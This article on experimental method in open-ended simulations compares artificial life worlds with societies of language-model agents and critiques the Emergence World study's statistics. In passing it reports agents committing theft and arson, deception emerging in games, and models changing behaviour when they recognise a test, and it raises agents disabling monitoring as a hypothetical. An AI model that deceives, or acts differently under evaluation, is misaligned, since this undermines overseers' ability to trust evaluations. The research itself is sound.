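# Experimental control in open-ended simulations of AI agents, with lessons from artificial life

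## Artificial life worlds and societies of language-model agents

Artificial life is the study of living systems by building things that behave like them, in software, robots or test tubes. Since about 1990, researchers in the field have run digital worlds in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for space and computing time. More recently, others have put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into shared environments and left them running for days or months. An agent society is a population of language-model agents that interact in a shared, persistent environment. Researchers have reported that governments, crime, religions or deception emerged in such societies.

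Experiments with artificial life and with societies of language-model agents follow the same outline. An experimenter builds a world (one simulated environment and its population), starts a run (one history of that world, from start to end) and observes what happens. The two kinds of experiment differ in how much is built into the inhabitants at the start, which affects what we can conclude from a surprising result.

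### Four digital worlds

All known life probably belongs to one family tree, so biologists have a sample of one and cannot easily tell general features of life from accidents of its history on Earth. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray imagined the ideal experiment as observing several planetary systems for billions of years, some essentially identical and others differing in one parameter, and digital worlds are a practical substitute for it.

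*Avida*, by Ofria and Wilke, describes an early artificial life world that failed. Steen Rasmussen built it in 1990 with a copying command that sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one. The programs soon began to copy code into each other, until no proper self-replicator survived. Ray's system, Tierra, avoided this by preventing programs from overwriting their neighbours' memory.

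An organism in Tierra is a short program with its own virtual processor, in a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. It reproduces by measuring its own length, reserving a free stretch of memory, copying itself there one instruction at a time and splitting off the copy. Variation comes mostly from random bit flips, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting organisms, taking older and more error-prone ones first. As a result, programs that copy themselves quickly and with few errors leave the most descendants, even though Ray wrote no measure of quality into the system.

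Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began work on Avida in 1993. Each organism is again a self-copying program, and it occupies one cell of a grid. The copying command occasionally writes a random instruction, and the offspring usually takes over a nearby cell, killing any organism already there. Fast copiers therefore outcompete slower ones, as in Tierra, but the experimenter can also reward other behavior. In the default environment, an organism gets a faster processor if it performs one of nine logic operations on numbers it reads in.

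Echo is closer to textbook ecology. In *The Ecology of Echo*, Hraber, Jones and Forrest describe agents whose genomes are strings of letters, where each letter is also a resource that agents need. An agent gets letters from its site, by trading or by killing other agents, and copies itself once it has enough to copy its genome. Mutation and mating change the strings. Each site takes letters from its agents as a tax, and an agent with too few dies. Whether one agent attacks another depends on a match between the attacker's hidden "condition" and the other's visible "tag", so an agent can look dangerous without ever fighting. Hraber and colleagues call this mimicry or bluffing, though the program only compares two strings.

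Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb in full. Up to 400 agents share a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A neural network grown from a string of bits controls each agent. It takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents and triggers five actions: reproduce, fight, turn left, turn right and move forward. A child's string mixes those of its two parents, with one bit flipped. Geb has no score or tax, so selection comes entirely from what agents do to each other.

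### The agent loop

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. To produce a reply, a program draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies. The model by itself stores nothing between calls.

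*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that wraps around the model. On each turn, the harness assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, its memory and the latest events, and the model writes a reply. The harness checks the reply for a command, such as sending a message or running code, carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt, and the loop repeats without a person's involvement.

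Many such loops sharing one environment form a society. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), each world holds 50 agents. Each agent has a fixed description of who it is, called a persona, and a memory that it writes itself. The agents talk in shared workspaces that resemble Slack, and each agent's actions change what the others encounter later.

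It is harder to say what corresponds to the organism in this design, where the persona stays the same throughout and text accumulates in memories and messages. A researcher could treat the agent as the thing that adapts, or could follow a phrase, a rule or a plan as it passes from one agent's memory to another's. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Tierra, because the same program both acts and gets copied.

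### What the inhabitants start with

Ray's ancestral program has 80 instructions, or 400 bits at five bits per instruction. Ray designed it only to copy itself, and 48 of the instructions serve only as address markers. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a typical Avida ancestor as having 100 instructions, of which about 15 do the copying and the rest are blank filler. Geb starts with an agent in every square, each with a genotype consisting of a single 0.

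A language model is trained on a large record of human society, so it can describe elections, markets, churches and confidence tricks before its first turn in any simulated world. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which proposes language agents as a new medium for artificial life, calls them "compressed socio-cognitive systems" and contrasts them with classic digital organisms, which are simple and interact by abstract rules. Language agents are complex and opaque inside, but they interact in plain language that anyone can read.

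Language agents' behavior is easier to read, which is a real gain, but an observer learns much less when a familiar institution appears among them. If they began to trade, the obvious explanation would be that they had learned about it from their training text. That explanation would not be available if something like trade appeared among the descendants of Ray's 80-instruction ancestor.

Digital worlds also contain their designers' ideas. Ray acknowledges that Tierra's operating system and instruction set determine which relationships between organisms are possible, and Channon gave Geb's agents a starting network that already contains an output for reproduction. But these built-in choices are few enough for a reader to check, while nobody can go through a language model's training data in the same way.

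### Emergence, open-endedness and alignment

Emergent behaviour is a population-level pattern that arises from interaction and that nobody wrote into the rules or instructions. Tierra's parasites are the standard example. A single bit flip in instruction 42 of the ancestor turns one address marker into another. The organism then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they can next to a full-length neighbour, because Tierra prevents organisms from writing to each other's memory but lets them execute it, so the short program can run its neighbour's copying code. When Ray put the parasite and the ancestor together, the two settled into a stable cycle. This behaviour fits the definition because Ray did not write the parasite and the behaviour disappears without the interaction.

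This definition does not require surprise. Hraber and colleagues list "unanticipated global behaviors" among the marks of a complex adaptive system, but whether a behavior is unanticipated depends on what the researcher expected.

Reports on language agents are harder to check against the definition. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents manage shared resources, attack each other and make declarations, and it finds deception even when the agents have no explicit permission to lie. The deception could be emergent, but it could also be what the same model would write with no society around it, if given the rules of a competitive game and asked for one move. The paper leaves to future work how far its results depend on the wording of the prompts.

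A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of things and does not settle into a fixed state or cycle. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon reports a near-consensus on this among artificial life researchers, although some also require complexity to keep growing. They do not agree on the details. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) hold that there are several kinds of open-endedness and no single test for it. One kind is the steady arrival of interesting new entities and interactions; another is the appearance of larger wholes, as when cells join into organisms that reproduce as units. Packard and colleagues concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but some such word is needed because a trivial program can produce new objects forever that are all statistically alike. The problem is severe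 in societies of language-model agents, because nearly every message an agent writes is a string that no one has written before.

The term "open-ended" is also used more loosely. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model ecologies, stresses that its agents have no objectives set in advance, and many people would call a simulation open-ended for that reason alone. But a society without a goal can still settle into repetition, so designers who choose to leave out a goal would also have to demonstrate continuing novelty.

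Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Researchers can observe behaviour in the logs, but they have to infer aims from it. The same lie in a game transcript could come from an agent pursuing an aim its developers would reject or from one playing the game as they would expect. Alignment researchers are interested in societies of agents because some failures might appear only when many agents interact for a long time. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for such runs, names behavioural drift, coalitions and the collapse of governance as examples.

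### Why open-ended runs are hard to control

An ordinary AI benchmark has a task and a score, so a researcher can change one thing and see whether the score moves. An open-ended run has no such score, so anyone comparing two runs must first decide what to count. Ray left out a score on purpose because he expected organisms free to invent their own standards of success to find ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of.

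The outcome of a run also depends on its history. Ofria and Wilke note that replicates in Avida, meaning independent runs under the same conditions with different random choices, always end up at different local optima. This is unsurprising because 26 instructions and 100 positions allow about 10^141 genomes, and a population can try only a tiny fraction of them. In an agent society, one early message can enter many memories and influence everything its readers write afterwards. If the world also takes in live data from outside, as Emergence World does, part of its history comes from events that experimenters cannot repeat.

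Runs are also long, and nobody knows beforehand how long they need to be. In Tierra's longest runs, organisms with genomes of about 80 to 90 instructions dominated at first, then were replaced within one or two million executed instructions by organisms of 400 to 800. The quiet period before that change lasted from 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions. An experimenter who stopped every run at 500 million would have seen the change in some worlds and concluded that the others were stable. Channon's later experiments with Geb took years of running time and billions of reproductions per run, but he still carried out 20 runs for each combination of settings. With language agents, every action requires at least one call to a model, so a single run with fifty agents acting once a minute for 65 hours would need at least 195,000 calls.

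Finally, it is hard to plan what to record when the outcomes are unknown in advance. Packard and colleagues point out that statistics can cover only the kinds of entities that somebody specified beforehand, but open-ended worlds are interesting because they produce other kinds. So researchers often look first and name things afterwards. Ray let one run go on for fifteen billion instructions without examining it in detail, then looked at an organism alive at the end and found that its copying loop did three copies per pass where the ancestor's did one. That finding is solid because anyone can read the code and count. "The agents founded a religion" is also a description chosen after the fact, but there is no comparable code to check it against.

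Anyone who reports emergent behaviour in an agent society therefore has six other explanations to exclude:

1. Chance: the random draws happened to fall that way, and another run from the same start would have gone differently.
2. Human action: a person wrote the decisive message, configured the agent that sent it or stepped in during the run, which is a particular worry on public platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
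3. The prompt: the persona, the rules or the list of available actions already asked for the behaviour or hinted at it.
4. Recall of training data: the model reproduced a familiar story about how towns, markets or cults develop, whatever had actually happened in the world.
5. Observer error: the researcher, or a language model that labelled the transcripts, read a government or a lie into text that contains neither.
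6. Recognition of a test: the model picked up signs that the world was an evaluation or a simulation, and its behaviour changed for that reason.

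## Repeating, replaying and branching a run

Suppose one agent in a simulated society robs another, and a researcher wants to know whether this was a fluke. The researcher could run the simulation again, which can mean three things. An exact replay reproduces the original history step by step. A replicate starts over with new random choices. A branch run restarts from a saved state of an earlier run, with or without a change.

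An exact replay lets a researcher collect data that the first run didn't record. For example, a researcher who forgot to record who spoke to whom on the third day can rerun the world with more recording switched on. A replay can't show how often robberies happen, because it repeats the same history, but replicates can. Branch runs show when a robbery became likely and, if the experimenter changes something at the restart, what the robbery depended on.

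Biologists who study evolution in the laboratory make the same distinction. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, call a set of replicates a "parallel replay experiment" and a set of restarts from stored samples an "analytic replay experiment". Of the 51 studies they surveyed, 35 used replicates and only five used restarts. They found that replicates usually reach similar overall reproductive success but differ more in their traits, and more still in their individual mutations. Something similar probably holds for agent societies. Two worlds may both "develop a government" and have little else in common, so a researcher who reports that replicates had similar outcomes should also report the level of detail at which they were compared.

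### Random seeds in digital worlds

A computer program normally generates random numbers with a formula that calculates each number from the previous one, producing a sequence that looks random. The first number is called the seed. If an experimenter runs the same program with the same seed, every mutation falls in the same place and the whole history repeats. Running it with a new seed produces a replicate. This repeatability is why Blount and colleagues say that researchers can perfectly reconstruct the histories of digital organisms.

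Reusing a seed helps less when the experimenter changes something in a branch. Suppose an experimenter restarts an Avida world from a saved state with the same seed but removes one organism. A random number that previously determined one organism's mutation may now determine where another's offspring goes, so the later history will differ even if the missing organism was unimportant. Comparing one changed branch with the original therefore means comparing two random histories. The experimenter needs many branches with the change and many without it, each with its own seed.

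### The citrate experiments

The best example of branching is an experiment on bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day the researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and grow. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations evolved the ability to use the citrate, although each went through billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population contained cells that could use it.

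Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in 2008. The ability to eat citrate might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it easier to evolve. One success among twelve replicates fits both explanations, but restarting from frozen cells could distinguish them. If the mutation was merely rare, cells from every date should produce citrate eaters at the same low rate, whereas if earlier mutations made the ability easier to evolve, cells frozen later should produce them more often.

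The team ran three experiments with cells from many points in the population's history. In the first, restarted populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the team spread very large numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the food source and waited for colonies to form.

| Experiment | Restarts | Restarts that produced citrate eaters | Generations from which their founders came |
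|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving populations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later, while 852 restarts from earlier cells produced none. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers compared the average generation of the successful founders with the average in a million random shuffles of the results. In the first experiment, the successful founders came from generation 31,750 on average, against 24,917 expected by chance. The probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed was 0.0085 in the first experiment, 0.0007 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The third experiment was the largest but gave the weakest result, mainly because a single clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. For all three experiments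 together, the probability was below 0.0001.

So the population's history mattered, partly because it changed whether weak citrate eaters could survive among their competitors. Blount and colleagues describe later work which found that the ability to eat citrate was slightly useful even to the ancestor. It became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, then slightly useful again after further mutations, so the earlier history was not simply preparation for the ability.

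Branching can also explain why one group won or another disappeared. In a different population from the same project, one lineage eventually displaced another that had been fitter early on. Restarts from early clones showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits, so their victory was not just luck. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) applied the method to the extinction of bacteria that could not eat citrate. These bacteria had lived alongside the citrate eaters for more than 10,000 generations.

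Researchers could use this design for an agent society almost unchanged. They would save the world at several dates, restart it many times from each, and see when the behaviour of interest becomes common. This would have the same limitation as the citrate restarts, which all came from one population. They explain that population's history but cannot show how often a fresh population would follow the same path.

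### Why a seed is not enough for language models

The random draws behind a language model's replies can also start from a seed, but fixing the seed does not guarantee that an agent society will be repeatable. Hosted models give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each fragment of text, and at zero the program always takes the most probable one.

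This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as the main reason that identical requests can produce different text, in an analysis that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and its code orders additions differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the service is. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities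 that a model assigns in an experiment. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two possible next fragments of text are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and all the text that follows, including other agents' replies, builds on that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab released code that performs additions in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built this code into SGLang, a program for running language models. They also added a seed for each request, so that replies repeat even when the temperature is above zero. SGLang ran 34 per cent slower on average with these changes, compared with a 61.5 per cent slowdown for the original code.

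This solves the problem for researchers who run a model on their own machines, provided they also fix the order in which agents take turns. It doesn't help those who send prompts to a company's servers, because they can't choose the code that runs there. Companies also retire models. *Emergence World* promises to name the closest available successor when one of its models is retired, but a run with a successor is a new experiment. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

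Live data also makes a run hard to repeat. Emergence World uses New York's current weather, news and access to the internet. The five worlds in its main study received weather and news on identical schedules, so these feeds did not cause the differences between worlds, but a later study would get different news. The developers can switch the feeds off, or they could record them once and replay the recording in every later run.

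Researchers can get some of the benefits of exact replay by storing every model reply and reading the replies back. This reproduces the history without calling the model, which is enough for checking an analysis or looking at an event again. It fails once a prompt changes, because the store holds no reply to the new prompt. Branch runs, however, do not need exact repetition. The citrate restarts by Blount and colleagues were not exact either, and they required living samples and many attempts. An agent society is easier to store than bacteria, since the equivalent of a frozen sample is a complete copy of the society's memories, messages, rules, resources and clock.

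### Emergence World

The main study on the Emergence World platform is a good test case because its results are dramatic and its reported evidence comes from single runs. It compares five worlds, each with ten agents, over 15 days. Four of the worlds each used a different language model to control all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. *Emergence World* describes a town with more than 40 locations, where agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and writing. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it runs out. They can pass laws with 70 per cent approval. Each agent has a role, such as resource strategist or conflict mediator, and the ten roles were the same in every world.

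The table combines the paper's figures with crime totals from the company's online account of *Emergence World*. A crime here is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| World | Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | All four models | 3 | 352 | 15 |
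| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within seven days. The Grok world ended after about four days. It and the Gemini world both had about 46 crimes a day while they lasted, so Grok's crime total was lower because its run was shorter.

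Emergence AI, the company behind the platform, ran each configuration "several times" and published one representative run of each. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but the general character of each world did not. This is much stronger evidence about the models than a single run would be, but readers cannot tell how much stronger, because neither account gives the number of runs or the results of the others.

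The missing figures would matter because chance alone can make one model's worlds look more peaceful. If the company ran three Claude worlds and three Gemini worlds, and the models made no difference, every Claude world would still have less crime than every Gemini world one time in 20. With four worlds of each kind, this would happen one time in 70, and with one of each, half the time. Even so, the gap of 683 crimes to none is so large that it would be surprising if the two models behaved alike in this town. Ranking the less extreme worlds would require the other runs. The paper explicitly makes no statistical ranking of the models and presents its observations as illustrations.

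The paper is less cautious about the mixed world. It reports that agents there change their behavior to match the agents around them, which it calls normative drift, and concludes that safety is partly a property of the society, not only of the model. The evidence is a comparison of crime rates, measured as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Crime rate in the single-model world | Crime rate in the mixed world |
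|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

With two or three agents per model, each average depends heavily on individual agents. The three Gemini agents had crime rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent. Two of them, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent, and the third committed three. Any difference between Gemini and the other models in this world is therefore mostly due to Flora and Mira. Flora's assigned role was to control the flow of resources, and Mira's was to run social experiments on other agents. To separate the effect of the model from that of the role, the company would have to run the mixed world repeatedly and give each role to a different model each time. The paper compares the risk researcher, Kade, under two models.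 Kade's crime rate was 0.07 per cent when Claude controlled the agent in the mixed world and 3.6 per cent when Grok did in the Grok world, but Kade's nine neighbours also differed between the two worlds.

Grok's tenfold drop, the most striking number in the comparison, might mean that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But the higher rate comes from a world that lasted four days and fell into a chain of retaliation within hours, so one early punch could account for much of it. Running several more Grok worlds would show whether such a chain always starts.

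The evidence for Claude comes from one episode. Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, and on day 10 Kade threatened Flora and stole from her twice. These are the only three violations by Claude agents in the mixed world, and the threat is not a crime under the study's definition. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. At the same underlying rate, we would expect about 1.3 violations in the Claude world and would see none about a quarter of the time. This calculation treats actions as independent, which favors finding a difference. The nine other Claude agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes, so the difference may well be real. But nobody in that world had burned down Kade's home, and Claude agents might retaliate against arson from the first day, without having absorbed any new norm.

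The mixed world's crime curve rose steeply and then flattened. The paper also takes this shape as support for drift, and suggests that the curve flattened because of saturation or growing restraint. According to the company's web account, the plateau began when seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation.

The reported counts also disagree. The web account gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown gives 237. The paper itself gives two figures for Flora's arsons, 56 and 28. These figures may come from different runs or counting rules, and the released logs may explain the differences. The drift hypothesis is plausible and important, but this study mainly shows that it is worth testing.

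Branch runs would be a good way to test whether Kade steals in retaliation for the fire. One could save the mixed world at the end of day 9 and restart it many times, with Kade's home burned in half of the branches and intact in the others. If Kade steals only after a fire, retaliation is the better explanation. If Kade steals about equally often in both, something in the first nine days has changed the agent, and branches from earlier dates could show when.

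### Counting worlds, not agents

Agents in a shared world influence one another, so a world with ten agents does not provide ten independent observations. Flora's fires affected every agent who used the library, and Kade stole in response to Flora. If a rerun had placed Flora somewhere else on day 4, the records of several agents might have changed together.

There is a standard formula for how much information such a group contains. Let *m* be the number of agents in a world, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents from the same world, which is 0 if sharing a world makes them no more alike and 1 if it makes them identical. For estimating an average across worlds, the *m* agents are worth only

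*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. With a thousand agents it comes to 2.0. However large the population, the value never exceeds 1/ρ, so an experimenter who wants more evidence has to run more worlds. The value 0.5 is only an example. To measure the real correlation one must compare several worlds run under the same conditions, which is another reason to publish all of them.

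The same reasoning applies to individual actions. The five published Emergence World runs contain 70,489 actions, which are valuable for describing those five histories, but the number of experiments is still five. Artificial life researchers generally count runs. Studies with Avida have used fifty populations, and Channon's experiments with Geb used twenty runs per setting. Agents in a society can't be counted as separate experiments because they interact, either directly or through what they leave in the environment.

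### When a behaviour never appears

A safety researcher will often want to report that something did not happen, for example that in five runs no agent tried to disable its monitoring. How reassuring is such a result?

Let *p* be the probability that the behaviour appears in a run. The probability that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives

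*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without the behaviour | 95% upper limit on its rate per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A behaviour that never appears in five runs could therefore still appear in almost half of all runs. With 29 clean runs, the upper limit falls to about 10 per cent. For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation the citrate researchers also used. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 × 10^12 ancestral cells, so they put the upper limit on the mutation rate at 3 divided by that number, or 3.6 × 10^−13 per cell per generation. If Lenski had kept only five of his twelve populations, chosen at random, he would have had a 58 per cent chance of never seeing a citrate eater.

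In Emergence World, the published Claude run had no crimes. From that run alone, the upper limit on the share of Claude worlds with at least one crime is 95 per cent, so the run barely narrows the range. If "several" means five runs and all five were free of crime, the limit is 45 per cent. Using the ten agents as *n* would give 26 per cent from a single run, but that would repeat the mistake of counting agents as worlds. These limits also apply only to runs of the same length under the same conditions, and only if the researchers would have noticed the behaviour. An audit of deception in the Claude world found false statements that the crime count had missed.

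If a behaviour appears in all *n* runs, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on its rate is 0.05^(1/*n*), or 55 per cent for five runs. A single run in which agents rob each other proves that this can happen, which is enough for some safety questions, but it provides very little evidence about how often to expect it.

### Robustness audits

Repeating a run shows how much the results vary by chance, but repeats with the same prompt will all share any peculiarity of that prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should also vary the choices that seem not to matter. Researchers should limit their claims to what held across the variations they tested.

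Their main evidence comes from a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times, with the run as the unit of analysis.

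*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), reports one of the largest effects. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 62 to 88 percentage points). Anyone who had tried only one format would have concluded, after 30 consistent runs, that these agents are cooperative or that they are selfish, depending on the format. Attributing the difference to format assumes that the two versions have the same content, which is a matter of judgement, since a bullet list may make the instruction to maximise one's payoff more prominent.

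Results also depended on the model. The largest difference between persona formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms or as a matter of risk had smaller effects, up to 19 points for GPT-5.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of play had a small but significant effect on cooperation for GPT-5.2 and no significant effect for the other models.

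In the follow-up, the researchers also measured how changing the persona from a paragraph to a list affected cooperation when an agent played against simple fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and when it played against another language-model agent. For GPT-5.2, the change moved cooperation by 27 points on average against fixed strategies and by 75 points against another agent. The effect was also larger against another agent for Claude and Gemini, but about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. An agent's sensitivity to such a change when tested alone therefore may not carry over to a group.

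A second simulation had 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. The format of the persona again changed how strongly GPT-5.2 agents clustered with those who shared their opinions, but it had almost no effect on clustering among Claude agents. The two papers disagree on other settings. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 agents clustered more when they saw ten recommended posts instead of five, and changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the second, the amount of activity had a clear effect and the number of posts did not. Differences between the experiments may explain this, and only the second paper corrected for multiple comparisons. Either way, audits need replication as much as the results they check.

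Ye and colleagues distinguish changes in how the prompt presents a situation from changes in the situation itself. If a result disappears when a bullet list becomes a paragraph, it probably depends on the implementation. If it disappears when the network connects different people, it may be real but limited to certain networks. More ambitious claims need more checking. A study that looks for interesting possibilities needs the least, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most.

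Ye and colleagues answer several objections. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to its details. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this, while researchers who run simulations with language models have not. Another is that language models are not people, so even robust simulations are not evidence about human society. Ye and colleagues accept that such evidence will remain weaker than studies of people. The objection has less force in alignment research, where the agents themselves are the subject. Sensitivity to prompts is also part of the finding there, since a developer cannot rely on an agent that behaves well only when its instructions come as a paragraph.

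The remaining objection is the amount of simulation required, which is a serious problem for long runs. *Emergence World* used the same prompts in all five worlds, so nobody knows whether its results would hold with a different prompt format. Thirty runs of each world would require about two million actions, and testing a second format would double that. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to produce the claimed result and stating which ones remain unchecked. Branching can reduce the amount of simulation further when the question concerns a particular event. Twenty-nine two-day branches from the end of day 9 take 58 days of simulated time, slightly less than four complete runs. If an event never happened in any of these branches, the upper limit on its probability would fall to 10 per cent, but only for worlds with the same first nine days.

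## Control worlds with the mechanism removed

Replicates can show that a pattern is reliable without showing what causes it. Suppose the agents in a simulated town each start with ten coins, and at every step each agent that still has a coin gives one to another agent picked at random. In every replicate, some agents will soon be much richer than others by chance, but a researcher who saw only the final balances might conclude that the rich agents were better at business.

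To test this explanation, the researcher needs a second world in which skill can't affect who gets the coins but everything else stays the same. If wealth is just as unequal there, the inequality in the first world isn't evidence of skill. Artificial life researchers have built control worlds like this since the 1990s, mostly to find out how much of what they saw was due to natural selection.

### Echo's neutral shadow

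In Echo, the artificial ecology where agents gather letters, trade and fight, some genotypes (complete genetic strings) last much longer than others. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, wanted to know how much of this persistence was due to adaptation. They gave each run a neutral shadow, a control population that copies the timing of births and deaths in the real run but chooses at random who reproduces and who dies. It works as follows:

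1. When an agent is born in Echo, the program picks a parent at random from the shadow population, with equal chances for every creature.
2. The child inherits its parent's genotype unless a mutation gives it a new one. The mutation rate is the same as in Echo.
3. When an agent dies in Echo, the program picks a shadow creature at random and removes it.
4. Nothing that happens in the shadow affects Echo.

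Shadow creatures have no location, gather no letters and never meet, so their genotypes are only labels, but some labels still spread by chance. In a shadow population of 100 with no mutation, the descendants of one creature eventually make up the whole population, and each creature has a 1 in 100 chance of being that one. A genotype that takes over in Echo may therefore have had no advantage.

Bedau and colleagues measured how long the genotypes in each population had existed, which is one of several "activity statistics" that researchers use to measure open-endedness. They then subtracted the shadow's figure from Echo's. The difference shows how much longer genotypes last when they affect survival and reproduction. If it is close to zero or negative, the persistence in Echo is not evidence of adaptation.

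The shadow is most useful when Echo's own figures look impressive. With almost no mutation, Echo usually contains a single genotype, whose age rises by one at every step. The same thing happens in the shadow, so the genotype's growing age is not evidence of success. With a very high mutation rate, nearly every child differs from its parent, and the two populations again behave alike. Between these extremes, the result depends on how often agents interact and how heavily the world taxes them. When both were very low, genotypes lasted about as long in the shadow as in Echo. When at least half of possible interactions took place and the tax was between 0.15 and 0.4, Bedau and colleagues found that genotypes lasted significantly longer in Echo.

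This comparison misses part of what selection does. The shadow population copies Echo's births and deaths, so if adaptation allows more agents to survive in Echo, the shadow population grows too. The difference between the two therefore reflects selection's effect on which agents reproduce and die, but not its effect on how many do.

### Passive runs in Polyworld

Organisms have become more complex over the history of life, but selection may not be the reason. The first organisms were about as simple as possible, so random change could only lead towards greater complexity. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) tested this explanation in Polyworld, a digital world whose agents see their surroundings and use neural networks to move, eat, mate and attack. Its measure of complexity was highest when an agent's neurons coordinated their activity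 but groups of them also specialised.

The researchers first ran Polyworld normally and recorded every birth and death. They then restarted it from the same initial conditions with natural births and deaths switched off. At each recorded birth, the program chose two random agents as parents, and at each recorded death, it killed a random agent. As a result, nothing an agent did could help it survive or reproduce. Unlike the creatures in Echo's shadow, these agents still saw, moved and acted, because the researchers needed to measure their neural activity.

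Yaeger and colleagues made ten such pairs of runs, each lasting 30,000 steps, or roughly 400 generations. For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew faster with selection, which makes sense because the starting agents couldn't keep up their numbers unless they evolved. Complexity in the normal runs then levelled off. The passive runs overtook them by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead, reaching an average complexity of about 0.33, against 0.275 in the normal runs.

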